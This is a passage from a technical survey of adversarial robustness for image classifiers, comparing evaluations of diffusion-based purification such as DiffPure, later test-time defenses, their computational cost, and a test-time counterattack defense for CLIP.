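On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used $t^*=0.1$, or 100 of the model's 1,000 steps. With the usual noise schedule, $\alpha(0.1)$ is about 0.90, so the first stage reduces the image's contrast to 95% and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 colour levels. Although this is much larger than the budget of 8 levels, a coordinated change to all the values is still about ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the direction of that change. As with Adaptive Denoising Purification, the denoising network therefore has to remove most of the change.

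A later stopping time hides more of the attack and also more of the picture. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images get steadily closer as noise is added, but clean accuracy fell throughout, and robust accuracy rose and then fell. They also proved that, with high probability, the distance between the purified image $\hat x$ and the clean image $x$ satisfies

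$$\|\hat x-x\|\;\leq\;\|\delta\|+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_1+\gamma\,C_2 ,$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's perturbation, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$. This bound is smallest when $t^*=0$, with no purification at all. It limits the damage the purifier can do to an image, but it doesn't show that purification brings an attacked image any closer to the clean one.

### A long chain of random steps

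In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) list three obstacles to attacking diffusion-based purification. The defense runs a deep network a hundred or more times, so gradients have to pass back through thousands of layers and can vanish or explode. Ordinary backpropagation also has to store the activations of all those layers in memory. Finally, fresh noise at every step makes each gradient unreliable.

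Memory was the most immediate problem. Lee and Kim, who re-evaluated DiffPure in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), could fit at most 20 denoising steps on a 40 GB graphics card. Nie and colleagues had avoided this limit with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation that retraces the first. The method doesn't store layers, so its memory use stays constant regardless of the number of steps.

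Nie and colleagues evaluated DiffPure carefully by the standards of earlier defenses. They ran AutoAttack on the complete defense and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws (EoT). DiffPure's accuracy was 81.40% under BPDA, the weaker attack that other purification papers relied on, and about 11 points lower under the attack that used the full gradient. But the adjoint method computes that gradient exactly only if the numerical solver is exact, and the solver's errors can build up.

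### Better gradients

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with ordinary backpropagation through a shortened copy of the defense, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They ran PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, then tested the resulting images on the real defense. Croce and colleagues had used a similar shortcut against Hedge Defense. With the smaller of two classifiers, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy when PGD used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used gradients from the shortened copy.

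SODEF, which passes features through a differential equation, showed the same weakness. An attack with adjoint gradients left it with 57.76% robust accuracy, apparently above its base model's 53.69%. Direct backpropagation reduced this to 49.28%, lower than any transfer attack did.

AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD here, reducing DiffPure's robust accuracy only to 63.60% with the same improved gradients. This may be partly because its APGD component adjusts its step size by comparing losses, which are partly random when the defense is randomized.

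Lee and Kim also tested GDMP, a variant that steers the denoising to keep the result close to the submitted image and so preserve its content. Steering made almost no difference to robustness under BPDA, but under their PGD attack accuracy was 38.44% without steering, 24.06% with the standard version, and 6.88% with a different similarity measure. Keeping the result close to an attacked image probably preserves the attack too.

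DiffAttack attacks the denoising itself. Besides the classification loss, it maximizes the distance between the noisy images $x_t$ on the way up and the images $x'_t$ at the same noise level on the way down:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[w(t)\,d(x_t,x'_t)\big],$$

with a weight $w(t)$ for each time. This gives the attacker a signal at many points along the chain, not only at its end. For memory, Kang and colleagues store just the intermediate images and recompute one segment of the chain at a time, a technique known as checkpointing. They reported lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points compared with earlier attacks. Later groups adopted the checkpointing but found little use for the extra loss.

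*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combined checkpointing with plain PGD, again with 200 steps and 20 draws. At 100 denoising steps per draw, such an attack needs 400,000 passes through the denoising network for each image, plus backpropagation. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83%, compared with 51.13% in Lee and Kim's test with their larger classifier. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the PGD steps gave 46.16%, both changes well within the random error of about 1.3 points.

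Two groups using different gradient methods had reached roughly the same range, and more computation no longer helped. Li and colleagues considered the figure reliable. They proposed a defense called ADBM, which fine-tunes the diffusion model on attacked images so that it learns to remove the perturbation along with the noise. ADBM outperformed DiffPure by an average of 4.4 points.

### When averaging cancels out

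A plateau like this one can also mean that the attack is stuck. Wang, Fu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Dent) argue in *DiffHammer* (2024) that averaging gradients over random draws can fail however many draws the attacker uses. Suppose that five purifications of an image give gradients of +2, +2, +2, −3 and −3 for some colour value. The average is zero, so the attack leaves the value unchanged, although raising it would make progress against three of the five.

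DiffHammer looks for the largest group of purifications that a single perturbation could defeat, and concentrates on that group:

1. Purify the current image ten times with different noise, and record each loss and its gradient at the purified image.
2. Estimate which small change would fool as many of the ten as possible.
3. Give each purification a weight according to how likely that change is to fool it.
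4. Take the weighted average of the gradients, pass it back through one representative purification, and update the image.

Step 4 saves time because the attacker backpropagates through the long chain once instead of ten times. It also makes the attack slightly weaker. Using all ten full gradients lowered accuracy by a further 3.5 points.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers across ten purifications of each image. Worst-of-ten accuracy is the share of images for which all ten answers are correct. They meant the second measure to reflect an attacker at a login screen, who can resubmit the same image and needs to succeed only once.

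| Attack on DiffPure, budget 8/255 | Average | Worst of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA | 70.74% | 36.72% |
| DiffAttack | 57.60% | 33.79% |
| PGD | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |

The first row is the baseline for the second column. Even without an attack, DiffPure misclassifies almost a quarter of the images at least once in ten tries. An image that the defense gets wrong 10% of the time has only a 35% chance of being classified correctly all ten times. Goodfellow made the same point about repeated submissions in 2019. This is a real weakness of random defenses, but it isn't evidence that an attacker can find an adversarial example that works reliably.

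### DiffBreak and the dispute over gradients

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, blame the gradients instead. They examined earlier implementations of checkpointing and reported errors in all of them. One type of error was a rounding difference that made the software query the denoising network at slightly different diffusion times in the forward and backward passes. They also say that DiffHammer's code implemented the shortened-copy gradient incorrectly. Their own software corrects these errors and runs the random draws in parallel.

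With corrected gradients, ordinary AutoAttack with only ten steps reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% when the evaluators purified each final image once. Kassis and colleagues compare this with the 62.11% that Liu and colleagues had reported. It is higher than ADBM's 45.83%, so the corrections did not produce a new low on this measure, but with only 256 test images the difference is within sampling error.

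AutoAttack caused the larger drop, reducing DiffPure's robust accuracy to 17.19%, under a stricter worst-of-ten test with 100 attack steps. Kassis and colleagues describe a protocol in which the evaluator checks ten purifications at every step and counts the image as broken if any one fails. An image can therefore get up to 1,000 chances to fail, so one that the defense misclassifies once in a thousand purifications would more often than not count as broken. A real attacker gains nothing from a failure on a private copy of the defense unless it happens again on the deployed system, which draws new noise.

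Kassis and colleagues call the usual test, which purifies each image once, statistically invalid because one random draw can't show how often the defense fails on a given image. They are right about individual images, but one fresh draw per image still gives an unbiased estimate of average accuracy over a whole test set. The test can't distinguish a defense that always fails on half the images from one that fails half the time on all of them.

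Their alternative is for the defense itself to purify the image several times and take a majority vote. With ten votes, DiffPure kept 39.45%. The voting version is also a fairer basis for comparing attacks, since one unlucky draw can't decide the result. The table gives the accuracies that three attacks left when all of them used the corrected gradients:

| Attack | DiffPure, worst of ten | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, majority vote |
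|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 17.19% | 39.45% | 16.80% |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% | 25.39% |

Kassis and colleagues conclude that neither specialized attack improves on the standard one. The evidence is good for DiffAttack, which did no better on DiffPure and, in a separate ImageNet test, left accuracy at 42.21%, compared with 32.81% for AutoAttack. The results for DiffHammer are mixed. Its 7-point advantage in the first column amounts to 18 images, which is probably more than chance, but the advantage disappears under majority vote and reverses on GDMP. This would make sense if DiffHammer concentrates on a group containing less than half of the purifications, because fooling that group is enough when a single failure counts but not when the majority decides.

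The corrected software also exposed a much larger error in the evaluation of MimicDiffusion, a newer defense that generates its image entirely from noise and uses the submitted image only to steer the process. Its reported robust accuracy was above 92%. The original attack had no meaningful gradient because differentiating through the steering requires second derivatives, which standard software switches off by default. With the right gradient and 128 purifications per image, majority-vote accuracy was 25.78% and 27.73% for the two classifiers tested, lower than DiffPure's. New variants continue to appear, including *NADD* (2026), which amplifies the noise.

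These are the main evaluations of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 in order, with results for the larger classifier wherever a group tested two:

| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient | Draws per step | Accuracy and how counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 20 | 71.29%, one purification |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Shortened copy | 20 | 51.13%, one purification |
| Li and colleagues | PGD | Full | 20 | 45.83%, one purification |
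| Wang and colleagues | DiffHammer | One representative chain | 10 | 42.54%, average of ten |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack | Full, corrected | 10 | 39.45%, majority of ten |

On these measures, the evaluations since 2023 differ by about 12 points. The more extreme figures, from 10% to 23%, come from counting any single failure.

### Comparison with adversarial training

An ordinary classifier has almost no robust accuracy at the usual budget, so 40% to 45% is a large gain, but adversarial training gained more. Lee and Kim compared purification with adversarial training using models from the same period. The last column shows their own improved purifier, which adds and removes noise eight times, starting with small amounts, and averages ten runs of this process. The accuracies are the lowest they report for each model.

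| Dataset and budget | Best adversarially trained model | DiffPure | Improved purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255, smaller networks | 63.4% | 46.8% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255, larger networks | 66.6% | 51.1% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5, smaller networks | 78.8% | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 39.1% | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 60.9% | 34.3% | 49.7% |

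Purification was clearly behind on three rows and level or slightly ahead on the other two. Neither of those two results has held up well for DiffPure. Under the $\ell_2$ budget, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's average accuracy with the larger classifier to 74.5%, compared with 82.3% for the best static model of that size. The ImageNet comparison used only 20 attack steps on the purifiers. In DiffBreak's test, DiffPure with one ImageNet classifier scored 29.7% under majority vote, below the 39.3% that Nie and colleagues had reported for an adversarially trained network of the same type.

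Adding diffusion purification to an adversarially trained classifier doesn't help. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure made such classifiers more robust, but Lee and Kim found the reverse. In their tests, purification lowered one classifier's robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2% with 100 noise steps, and to 53.0% with 200. Wang and colleagues found that DiffPure lowered another model's robust accuracy from 60.0% to about 52% on average. As with AID-Purifier, a purifier can reduce robust accuracy more when the base model is more robust.

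### Attacks that nobody trained for

DiffPure's designers didn't rest their case on the standard budget alone. The purifier works with an existing classifier, so nobody has to retrain it, and it makes no assumption about the kind of attack. Adversarial training mostly protects against the perturbations it used. Nie and colleagues tested this with three attacks, including StAdv, which shifts pixels to slightly different positions instead of changing their colours:

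| Defense | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 1.0 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on $\ell_\infty$ | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on $\ell_2$ | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Training designed for unseen attacks | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

The accuracies in the DiffPure row were measured with adjoint gradients and are surely too high. But even if better gradients lowered every entry by 25 points, DiffPure would still have about 30% accuracy against StAdv, many times that of a model trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Li and colleagues also report that ADBM did much better than adversarial training on unseen attacks, although unlike DiffPure it needs attacked images for training.

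Kassis and colleagues found an unseen attack that DiffPure does not withstand. They reasoned that the defense's noise easily hides sharp changes to individual pixels, so they used smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels. They limited the change with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to a person, instead of setting a fixed limit for each colour value. On ImageNet, with 16 draws per step and a majority vote over 8 purifications, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 0%. On CIFAR-10, with 128 draws and 128 votes, it fell to about 3%, and accuracy was 0.8% with an adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier.

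These figures aren't comparable with results for a budget of 8/255, because the attacker may change some values by more than 8 levels. They are still evidence against the claim that purification defends against attacks in general. It defends against some attacks that adversarial training misses, but an attacker who knows about the purifier can choose one that it doesn't defend against.

### Randomness or denoising

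If the remaining robustness comes mostly from noisy gradients, a stronger attack could remove it. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the randomness has raised this concern about gradient masking.

Nie and colleagues thought randomness was important. When they switched to a deterministic reverse process, leaving only the initial noise random, accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with their stronger attack and got 45.83% for the random process and 41.21% for a deterministic one. The set-ups weren't identical, but accuracy with the random process was about 25 points lower in the second study, while accuracy with the deterministic process was nearly the same. Most of the benefit that Nie and colleagues attributed to randomness seems to have come from AutoAttack being less effective against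 random defenses.

Lee and Kim's results fit this. Using five denoising steps after 100 noise steps, they measured 44.8% for the random process and 37.2% for the deterministic one. After 200 noise steps, the figures were 50.4% and 51.3%, so the random process no longer had an advantage.

Li and colleagues also shortened the deterministic process from 100 steps to a single pass through the denoising network. Accuracy was 91.80% on clean images and 41.41% under attack. A single pass removes the long chain, the memory problem and any intermediate noise, so only the initial noise can still hinder the attacker. Denoising therefore probably accounts for a good part of the accuracy that remains under attack. An evaluator could measure the initial noise's contribution by fixing that noise and revealing it to the attacker, much as Croce and colleagues did with the contrastive defense.

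## Later classifier defenses and the cost of inference

After the 2022 study, two groups also reported that lighter defenses for image classifiers improved on adversarially trained base models by one or two points, under attacks that included the defense. These gains are more credible than most of those from 2020 and 2021, partly because the new methods do much less at test time (one doesn't adapt to the input at all).

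### Gains of one or two points

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, edit the last layer of a trained network. That layer multiplies the network's features by a matrix of weights, with one column $\beta_c$ for each class. The researchers run the training images through the network, find the principal directions $u_i$ of the features, and measure how much the features vary along each direction ($\lambda_i$). Each direction then gets a score for each class:

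$$s_c(u_i)=\lambda_i\,(\beta_c^{\top}u_i)^2 .$$

For example, a direction with variance 4 and weight 0.5 scores 1, and a direction with variance 0.1 and weight 2 scores 0.4. Natural images hardly differ along the second direction, but an attacker who shifts the features along it changes the class score four times as much as an equal shift along the first would. The method keeps the highest-scoring directions for each class and removes the rest from the last layer.

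All of this happens once, before any test image arrives. The resulting classifier is static and runs as fast as before, so AutoAttack is a suitable test. The table shows results for four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten directions per class.

| Base model | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, edited | Gain | Gain using the lowest figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
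| Engstrom | 49.25% | 50.75% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Rice | 53.42% | 54.64% | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| Carmon | 59.53% | 60.72% | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| Wang (2023) | 67.31% | 67.29% | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The last column compares the lowest accuracy that Singh and colleagues report for each version under any attack, to correct for an oddity in the results. Accuracy under AutoAttack shouldn't be higher than under one of its four attacks alone, but the original Rice model had 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack and 50.12% under APGD with cross-entropy, one of the four.

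The gain is about one point for the three older models and disappears for the strongest one, whose training data included many synthetic images as well as CIFAR-10. That model gained 0.19 points when the number of directions was tuned for the best result.

Singh and colleagues also built a version that adapts at test time by computing the directions from test images instead of training images. Under transfer attacks from the base model, it was 0.5 to 1.5 points less robust than the static version on three of four networks and 0.8 points more robust on the fourth.

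Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, silence part of the network instead. They had found that a successful attack lowers the activations of neurons important to the correct class by about a third on average, and raises those of neurons important to the wrongly predicted class by about as much. Their defense tries to block this shift:

1. Before deployment, rank the neurons in a late layer by their importance to each class. One way is to switch off each neuron in turn and measure how far the class's score drops.
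2. Add a little random noise to the test image and run the network to get a provisional label.
3. Run the network again without the noise, keeping only the 50 neurons most important to the provisional label, out of 512 or 640.

The mask depends on the image, so the defense adapts in a loose sense, but it involves no optimization and only two forward passes.

If the provisional label is wrong, the mask keeps the wrong neurons, which makes transfer attacks from the base model an obvious threat. Kulkarni and Weng therefore counted an image as broken if any of nine attacks succeeded. They ran AutoAttack, RayS and APGD with EoT on the complete defense, and computed six more attacks on the base model. Their transferred APGD attacks always submitted the highest-loss image, as Croce and colleagues recommend. These are the results for one WideResNet-34-10, a large CIFAR-10 network:

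| Version | AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| Noise only | 56.19% | 56.14% |
| Mask only | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| Noise and mask | 59.61% | 57.88% |

Measured with AutoAttack alone, the gain would have been 3.4 points, about twice the gain under all nine attacks. Across six CIFAR-10 base models, the gains under all nine attacks ranged from 0.9 to 1.8 points. On ImageNet, they ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 points.

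The combined gain is hard to interpret because neither the noise nor the mask helps alone. The noise may restore the correct label for some images that a transfer attack has pushed just across the decision boundary. Without the mask, a gradient attack on the noisy network can cause those images to be misclassified again, but the mask may hinder that attack. The defense divides the provisional scores by 0.01 before turning them into class weights for the mask, so a lead of 1 over the second class becomes a lead of 100, and the second class gets a weight of about $4\times10^{-44}$. The gradient then provides almost no information about how changing the image would change the mask.

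Kulkarni and Weng describe the mask as soft and say that gradients can flow through it. But none of their nine attacks uses a gentler version of the mask when computing the gradient, and an attack that did might reduce the gain further.

They also ran their nine attacks on Hedge Defense, SODEF and Anti-Adversary, each with three base models. Robust accuracy changed by between −0.40 and +0.50 points, similar to the changes in the 2022 study.

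### Two proposals from 2025

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, report larger gains from averaging. They shift the image by up to $d$ pixels in each direction, run every shifted copy through the network to a chosen layer, move the resulting feature maps back into line and average them:

$$\hat\phi(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_{g_i}\big(\phi(g_i(x))\big), \qquad N=(2d+1)^2 .$$

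Here $g_i$ is a shift, $\phi$ is the network up to that layer and $A_{g_i}$ moves the features back. There are 9 copies with $d=1$ and 49 with $d=3$. Every image gets the same shifts and there is no optimization, so this is a static classifier that takes more computation.

The researchers argue that the perturbation disturbs each copy differently, so averaging $N$ copies shrinks the disturbance by a factor of about $\sqrt N$. This is plausible for a perturbation made for the unshifted image, but an attacker who includes the shifts in the attack can look for a perturbation whose effects on the copies add up.

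Lao and colleagues tested such an attacker on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a smaller network:

| Attack | Base model | With averaging, attack ignores the shifts | With averaging, attack includes the shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 46.37% | 55.17% | 52.39% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 47.38% | 55.53% | 52.73% |
| Ensemble of attacks | 45.90% | 53.68% | 50.95% |
| AutoAttack | 44.11% | 49.78% | Not reported |

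Under PGD, the gain falls from 8.8 points to 6.0 when the attack includes the shifts, which would still be large for a method of this kind. The lack of a result for AutoAttack with the shifts matters because AutoAttack lowered accuracy more without them than any of the other attacks did with them. If AutoAttack returned clean images when it failed, as it does by default, about 59% of the images in that test had no perturbation.

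Another result raises doubts about the base models' figures. For a WideResNet-34 trained with TRADES, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.81% to 54.02%. Croce and colleagues had measured 53.9% for a TRADES-trained model with no defense added. The two networks may differ, but if they are the same published model, nearly all of the gain comes from an unusually low starting figure.

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, propose a defense that optimizes on every image. They examined images from seven attacks, including PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, and found that when classifiers mislabel attacked images, their predictions often have low entropy, meaning high confidence. Stronger attacks tended to produce lower entropy. On natural images, by contrast, low entropy usually means the label is right.

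Their method, REAL, is an addition to purifiers that minimize a label-free loss $L_{\text{aux}}$, such as SOAP. It first looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the classifier less certain,

$$\min_\delta\; L_{\text{aux}}(x+\delta)-b\,H(x+\delta),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction and $b$ is a weight that increases with the estimated strength of the attack. It then changes the image again to lower the entropy.

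Raising the entropy first avoids Dent's problem of reinforcing a confident mistake, but entropy doesn't depend on which class is correct. With two classes, the first stage pushes every prediction towards 0.5, and the second pushes each one towards 0 or 1, depending on which side of 0.5 it is on. So the auxiliary loss has to move the image to the correct side, and an attacker can search for images that the loss moves to the wrong side.

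An attacker can also control how confidently the model misclassifies an image. DeepFool, one of the seven attacks, stops close to the decision boundary, and its images already had higher entropy than most. Ma and colleagues report that REAL greatly improves existing purifiers, but the improvement shows robustness only if it holds against attacks that run or approximate both stages.

### What a prediction costs

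The running times in the 2022 study, 2 to 518 times those of the base models, include several kinds of computation. A forward pass runs an image through the network once. A backward pass computes gradients, and takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes if it includes gradients for the weights, or about as much as one if it doesn't.

| Method | What it adjusts to each image | Forward passes | Backward passes |
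|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Feature Inference | Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability-Guided Defense | The mask | 2 | 0 |
| Shifted copies | Nothing | 9 or more | 0 |
| Anti-Adversary | The image | 4 | 2 |
| Hedge Defense | The image | 21 | 20 |

By this count, Anti-Adversary needs the same amount of arithmetic as six to eight forward passes, and Hedge Defense needs the same amount as 41 to 61. Croce and colleagues measured a running time of 8 times the base model's for Anti-Adversary and 46 times for Hedge Defense.

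The actual time also depends on the hardware. Singh and colleagues found that Anti-Adversary took 7.9 times as long as the base model for a WideResNet-34-10 but only 5.5 times as long for a much smaller network, probably because the small network doesn't fully use the graphics card.

The delay also depends on whether the passes can run in parallel. A service with enough hardware can process all the shifted copies of an image at once, so averaging need not add much delay. But each of Hedge Defense's 20 updates has to wait for the one before, as does each of the hundred or so denoising steps in diffusion purification.

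### The same computation in a larger model

An owner could use the computation for a larger static model instead of adding a defense. Kulkarni and Weng tested two networks trained with the same method, DAJAT, a variant of adversarial training, so the two can be compared fairly directly. Except for the two marked "about", the times below were measured by Singh and colleagues on a close relative of ResNet-18 and on WideResNet-34-10. Those two are estimates from the multiples in the earlier studies.

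| System | Robust accuracy, worst of nine attacks | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.45% | 0.28 ms |
| ResNet-18 with SODEF | 52.95% | 0.51 ms |
| ResNet-18 with Interpretability-Guided Defense | 53.36% | about 0.55 ms |
| ResNet-18 with Anti-Adversary | 52.45% | 1.51 ms |
| ResNet-18 with Hedge Defense | 52.55% | about 13 ms |
| WideResNet-34-10, no defense | 57.72% | 0.86 ms |

The larger network gains 5.3 points for an extra 0.59 milliseconds. Anti-Adversary takes longer than that and gains nothing, and Hedge Defense takes about 15 times as long as the larger network to gain 0.1 points.

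Interpretability-Guided Defense compares more favorably with the WideResNet when inference is measured in multiplications instead of time. The WideResNet needs about 12 times as many multiplications as the ResNet-18, so it gains about 0.5 points for each additional ResNet-18 pass's worth of computation, while the defense gains 0.9 points for its one extra pass. On a device limited by energy, the defense could be the better choice. Adding the mask to the WideResNet combines the two approaches and reached 59.2% to 59.4%.

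Better training can improve robustness more than either option without slowing down predictions. The strongest model in Singh and colleagues' tests was a WideResNet-28-10 trained with synthetic images, which had 67.31% accuracy under AutoAttack. Networks of that size took 0.38 milliseconds per image, less than the ResNet-18 with its mask. The synthetic images add a lot of computation to training, but the model only has to be trained once. Singh and colleagues counted this model among the state of the art in 2023, and adaptive defenses would compare less favorably with any stronger static model released since then.

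### Making attacks expensive

The extra computation might still be worthwhile if it forces the attacker to do even more. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways for a classifier to be robust in practice. Small changes may have little effect on its predictions, or harmful changes may exist but take too much computation to find. Encryption relies on the second, and Rusu and colleagues tried to build a defense on it, without claiming that their classifier was robust.

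For each image, their defense trains a small neural network to predict each pixel's colour from its coordinates. It stops after ten passes through the pixels and gives the classifier the activations of a middle layer instead of the colours. A secret 64-bit key determines the small network's starting weights and the order of the pixels. The attacker knows everything else, including the classifier's weights. Clean accuracy was 93.08% with the right key, but with 100,000 guessed keys it averaged about 30% and never exceeded 57%.

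Guessing the key is therefore hopeless, but the attacker doesn't need it. The table shows the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy under four kinds of attack, with a budget of 8/255:

| Model used to compute the attack | Accuracy of the defended classifier |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 81.91% |
| Ten copies of the defense with other keys | 75.64% |
| Classifier adversarially trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 54.97% |
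| Ten simplified copies of the defense, attacked with BPDA | 51.17% |
| Classifier adversarially trained on $\ell_2$ attacks | 39.20% |
| All 23 of these models | 37.04% |
| Trained bypass | 35.32% |

Rusu and colleagues built the bypass by freezing the defended classifier and training a new network to replace the secret transformation, so that the classifier again gave the right labels. The combination had 95.35% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD. An attacker trains the bypass once and can then attack any number of images without running the defense. The same method reduced the accuracy of an earlier key-based defense, which shuffles blocks of pixels, to 0%.

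Preparing each image takes about as much computation as classifying it with the very large WideResNet-70-16. The 35.32% accuracy is an upper bound because it was measured against an attacker who lacks the key. The much smaller static WideResNet-28-10 reaches 67.31% against an attacker who knows everything about it.

Yeh, Yu and Lu (2024), in *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, try more directly to make attacks require more computation. Their defense starts with a purifier trained to turn an attacked image into an "overcorrected" version of the clean one. To make this training target, they move the clean image $K$ steps in the direction that lowers the loss for its correct class, the reverse of PGD.

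When Yeh and colleagues moved images ten steps using the correct labels, an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 0.18% to 99.86%. This says little about the defense, because the steps effectively write the correct label into the image. At test time, the purifier has to work without labels, and the gains were smaller:

| Steps in training | AutoAttack that ignores the purifier, WideResNet-28-10 | BPDA, VGG16 |
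|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.00% | 47.37% |
| 1 | 88.79% | 56.34% |
| 3 | 86.14% | 59.94% |
| 7 | 69.04% | 52.31% |

The two columns use different classifiers, so the attack may not account for the whole difference between them. One overcorrecting step helps in both.

This purifier is a fixed network, but the full defense is adaptive. Yeh and colleagues use the purifier to steer a diffusion model at every denoising step, and add a second diffusion path so that an attack through the complete defense takes more computation. Their own attacks use as many diffusion steps as the defense. An attacker could first try attacking a shortened copy of the defense, since that worked against both Hedge Defense and DiffPure.

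### Who pays for the extra computation

As Dent's designers argued, a defense that uses more computation also makes a direct attack use more, and the ratio between the two stays about the same. In Lao and colleagues' tests, for instance, a 100-step PGD attack took 8 times as long when it included the shifts, while the defender had to process at least 9 copies of each image.

The totals usually favour the attacker, who pays only for the images they attack. Suppose a service classifies a million images a day and adds a defense that multiplies its computation by 50. An attacker prepares 100 images with 100 steps each, and each step costs as much as three predictions:

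| Daily cost, in forward passes of the base model | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Service | 1,000,000 | 50,000,000 |
| Attacker, direct attack | 30,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Attacker, transfer from the base model | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Randomness can help the defender by increasing the computation an attack needs. If the attacker has to average over 20 draws at each step, the direct attack takes 30 million passes instead of 1.5 million. That might deter an attacker with little at stake, but it would not deter one who expects to gain more than the computation costs. Such an attacker could also reuse a successful image wherever the same defense runs.

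The last row of the table matters most, because the attacker can choose whichever successful attack takes the least computation. Transferred images were enough to remove Dent+'s and SODEF's apparent gains, and a single $\ell_2$-trained classifier brought Rusu and colleagues' defense within four points of their best attack. Encryption that works as intended doesn't have this weakness, because each extra bit in a key doubles the work of guessing it while adding almost no work for the defender, and nobody knows an easier attack.

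## Test-time defenses for CLIP

Adaptive defenses attracted new interest around 2025 as a way to protect CLIP, a 2021 model that classifies an image by matching it to text. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which its designers trained together on 400 million images with captions. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the training brought the embeddings of an image and its caption close together. To sort photographs into new classes, a user only has to write a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". With $f(x)$ for the image's embedding and $t_k$ for the embedding of description $k$, CLIP gives class $k$ the probability

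$$p_k=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),t_k)/0.01\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(f(x),t_j)/0.01\big)} .$$

Suppose the similarity is 0.28 for a dog, 0.25 for a cat and 0.20 for a car. Dividing by 0.01 turns these small differences into a 95% probability for the dog. An attacker who raises the cat's similarity by slightly more than 0.03 changes the label.

CLIP has almost no adversarial robustness without a defense. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) tested it on 13 datasets and measured an average accuracy of 62.6% on clean images and 0.1% under ten steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255. The usual remedy is adversarial fine-tuning, which continues CLIP's training on attacked images. This takes a lot of computation for a model of CLIP's size and can reduce its ability to handle classes it wasn't trained on. Three versions of CLIP adversarially fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a small photo dataset, averaged only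 36% to 47% on clean images and 4% to 10% under attack. A test-time defense avoids retraining and usually keeps most of the clean accuracy.

### The test-time counterattack

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, proposed the test-time counterattack (TTC), which they describe as the first test-time defense for CLIP. It attacks the submitted image a second time, in the hope of undoing the first attack:

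1. Add weak random noise $n$ to the image and measure how far the embedding moves, relative to its length: $\tau=\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|_2/\|f(x)\|_2$.
2. If $\tau$ is above a threshold, 0.2 in Su and Balogh's tests, treat the image as clean and classify it as usual.
3. Otherwise, start from a random change and take a few PGD steps towards the change that moves the embedding farthest, $\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq 4/255}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2$.
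4. Classify the changed image.

The first two steps form a gate meant to leave clean images alone. It relies on what Xing and colleagues call "false stability", the tendency of attacked images' embeddings to move unusually little under weak noise.

The counterattack in step 3 uses no information about the correct class. For a small change, $f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding. Since $J\delta$ and $J(-\delta)$ have the same length, two opposite changes score equally well, and the random start largely determines which one the defense follows. TTC can still work against an ordinary attack, probably because PGD leaves the image near a peak of the classification loss, where most large moves lower the loss, but an attacker who expects the counterattack can stop elsewhere.

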